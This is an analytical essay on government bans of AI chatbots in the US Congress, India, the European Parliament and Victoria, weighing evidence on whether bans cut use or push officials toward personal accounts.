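The American rules changed because the products changed. When the House blocked Copilot, its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, said the ban applied to the commercial version and that her office would look at a government version once there was one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024) reported that, five days after the block, she told staff about the planned review. That spring the Committee on House Administration gave some of its staff ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer plan, to test, according to a committee progress report.

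Among executive agencies, the Departments of Energy, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture and the Social Security Administration had also taken steps to ban generative AI tools by April 2024, according to GZERO Media. In August 2025, the government arranged for every agency to buy ChatGPT Enterprise for a dollar.

FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* describes a Senate system from October 2025 that separates tools cleared for non-sensitive data from those cleared for official Senate data. Copilot Chat, Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise were the first tools cleared for official data. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the memo announcing them, which promises that what staff type into Copilot stays in Microsoft's government cloud but doesn't give a retention period. McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate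 lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reported in September that Senate offices still may not use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety.

India's rule was the broadest. An internal advisory dated January 29, 2025, which Reuters reported the following week, told finance ministry staff to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers and devices. The ministry drafts the national budget, and traders would pay well to learn of a tax change early. But the advisory covered only office equipment, so it did little to stop officials from using the same tools on their own phones.

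Politico reported in February 2026 that the European Parliament's IT department had switched off writing assistants, summarising tools and similar features on the tablets and phones it issues to members and staff. Some of these features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself. An official could therefore have sent a confidential email to a provider by tapping "summarise", without ever opening ChatGPT. The department also advised members to take similar precautions on their private devices.

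The main reason for bans on DeepSeek is the power Chinese intelligence agencies have over Chinese companies, and the bans apply to DeepSeek's own service. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, although it offered DeepSeek's open-weight model on its Azure cloud.

### Do bans reduce use or move it?

The effect of a ban is hard to measure because the office network stops recording visits to ChatGPT whether employees have given up chatbots or switched to using them on their phones. No published study seems to have counted officials' AI use on both office and personal devices before and after a ban.

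The best measurement of ChatGPT use inside a public body comes from the Australian state of Victoria. In 2024 the state's information commissioner investigated a child protection worker who had apparently used ChatGPT to write a court report on a child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences. Network records showed that nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 percent of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, though some may only have been curious. At the time, the department relied on general rules about privacy and technology and had no specific guidance on chatbots. The commissioner ordered it to block ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a dozen similar services for child protection staff for two years. No comparable count for the period after the block seems to be public.

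Surveys can find AI use that a network can't record, though people may also hide it from pollsters. Researchers led by Jonathan Bright at the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 British workers in health, education, social care and the emergency services in late 2023. Twenty-two percent used generative AI at work, and only 32 percent thought their employer's guidance on it was clear. For a report published in early 2026 and sponsored by Google, which sells AI to governments, the polling firm Public First surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Among keen users whose employers gave them little support with AI, about two-thirds logged in to personal accounts at work and 70 percent had used AI without telling their manager. These respondents were the people most likely to work around a rule, so the shares among all public servants must be much lower.

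The clearest evidence of what a sudden block does comes from outside government. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator made OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in the country for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that evade internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Most civil servants know less about such tools than programmers do, but they can get around a block at work by using a phone with its own data connection.

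Approved tools seem to draw many people, but far from all, away from personal accounts. Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic, reported in January 2026 that the share of workplace AI users with personal accounts had fallen from 78 to 47 percent in a year, while use of company accounts more than doubled. Netskope sells software for controlling this behaviour, and its customers are mostly businesses, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures.

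Individual cases in Congress show the same pattern. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna told The Washington Post that many staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and that she prefers Grok, which is not among the chatbots the Post lists as cleared for either chamber. A former senior House staffer described AI use in his office as a "free-for-all". Senator Ben Ray Luján told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*) that he used the free version of ChatGPT, partly for questions about his health after a stroke. Although this use was personal, a foreign intelligence service would also be interested in a senator's health.

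### The case for a ban

A ban that people obey prevents every kind of exposure at the provider, because there is no log to steal, subpoena or hand to a reviewer. The institution also does not have to check a retention setting. Even partial compliance helps if staff would otherwise be allowed to use whatever consumer account they like.

Blocking also makes breaches easier to notice. If nobody is supposed to use ChatGPT, any connection to it is worth investigating. An agency that allows it has to work out which of thousands of uploads were improper. CISA's alerts seem to have worked this way, though the review that followed led to no known change in the rules. A formal ban may also help an agency keep the deliberative process privilege if an official pastes a draft into a consumer account without permission.

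Bans on a single provider have the best record, or at least burden officials the least. An official who loses access to DeepSeek can use another chatbot of similar quality, so she has little reason to evade the rule. A ban based on a company's legal position also remains justified when its product improves.

Supporters of bans also argue that they are simple to state. India's advisory can be stated in one sentence, whereas rules that depend on the tool and the data confuse people. House staff may use Claude but Senate staff may not, according to a speaker from the POPVOX Foundation quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that staff were unsure what the rules permit in every session she taught on Capitol Hill. Wilson works for POPVOX, a nonprofit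 that trains congressional staff, and was asking for $1 million for a new training office, but the Post's interviews also suggest confusion about the rules.

A ban on "AI" gets harder to state as companies build AI into search engines, word processors and phones. Judge Neals had to allow for legal research tools in his written ban, and the European Parliament had to turn off individual features. In 2023 an official could obey a ban by avoiding one website, but now she has to know which features on her tablet send text to a server.

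### The case against

The main objection is that officials who ignore a ban use the accounts with the worst terms. Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on what the ban replaces. Suppose staff already have an enterprise account, and a ban would stop most of them but leave a share s of the use going on in personal accounts. If a chat in a personal account is k times as likely to be exposed as one in the enterprise account, the ban increases total exposure when

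s × k > 1.

If a fifth of the use continues on personal accounts, the ban does harm only if a personal chat is more than five times as likely to leak as an Enterprise chat. Nobody has measured this ratio, but the Times lawsuit gives some idea of it. The court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats and hand over 20 million of them, and both orders excluded Enterprise chats, so the ratio was very large for disclosure in that case. It may be close to one for a break-in, because an intruder in the provider's main systems could reach both kinds of chat.

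If staff have no approved account, a ban reduces their use of consumer accounts, and it can increase exposure only if it pushes them from monitored office computers to unmonitored phones. The House's 2023 rule was therefore defensible when it was made, but it would be harder to defend now that enterprise accounts are cheap.

A ban can also push officials onto personal accounts, which leaves the institution without useful records while the provider still holds the risky ones. A records officer can later find prompts that an official typed into the institution's own system, but only the official and the provider have those from a personal account. That may suit an official who doesn't want anyone to know she asked, but a person who loses a benefits decision then has no record of the prompts to request.

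There is less evidence on lost usefulness. The Italian programmers recovered within days, but partly by evading the block, so this doesn't show that they could do without the tool. One restriction in the House probably does push people to other chatbots. According to the Post, Copilot refuses political requests such as criticism of a party, and criticising the other party is a large part of a congressional aide's job. Only about half of the 6,000 licences are in use. An aide who has to use another chatbot for that work may well keep using it for the next task, which could be confidential.

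Slow approval has a similar effect. Wilson testified that the House puts every new tool through the same review whatever its risk, that approval often takes more than a year, and that some applicants never get an answer. She proposed a faster route for low-risk tools and full review for any that handle sensitive data about members or constituents. Her claim that delay does not make the House more secure is too strong, since a year-long review may find a real flaw. But during the review the tool is in effect banned, although nobody decided to ban it, and aides who want it can already get it on their phones.

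Bans are weaker still when they aren't enforced. House staff who break the AI rules can in theory lose access or their jobs, or even go to prison, but nobody the Post interviewed knew of this happening. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has started unannounced spot checks on its staff. Such checks can find a forbidden AI-written paragraph in a memo, but not a question that an aide asked a chatbot and never copied into a document.

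Exceptions also weaken a ban, because senior people are the most likely to get them and have the most sensitive documents. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) treated Gottumukkala's case as a sign that officials keep turning to public tools even when they have enterprise ones. CISA could have limited the damage by granting his exception for an enterprise account, because the preservation order did not cover those accounts.
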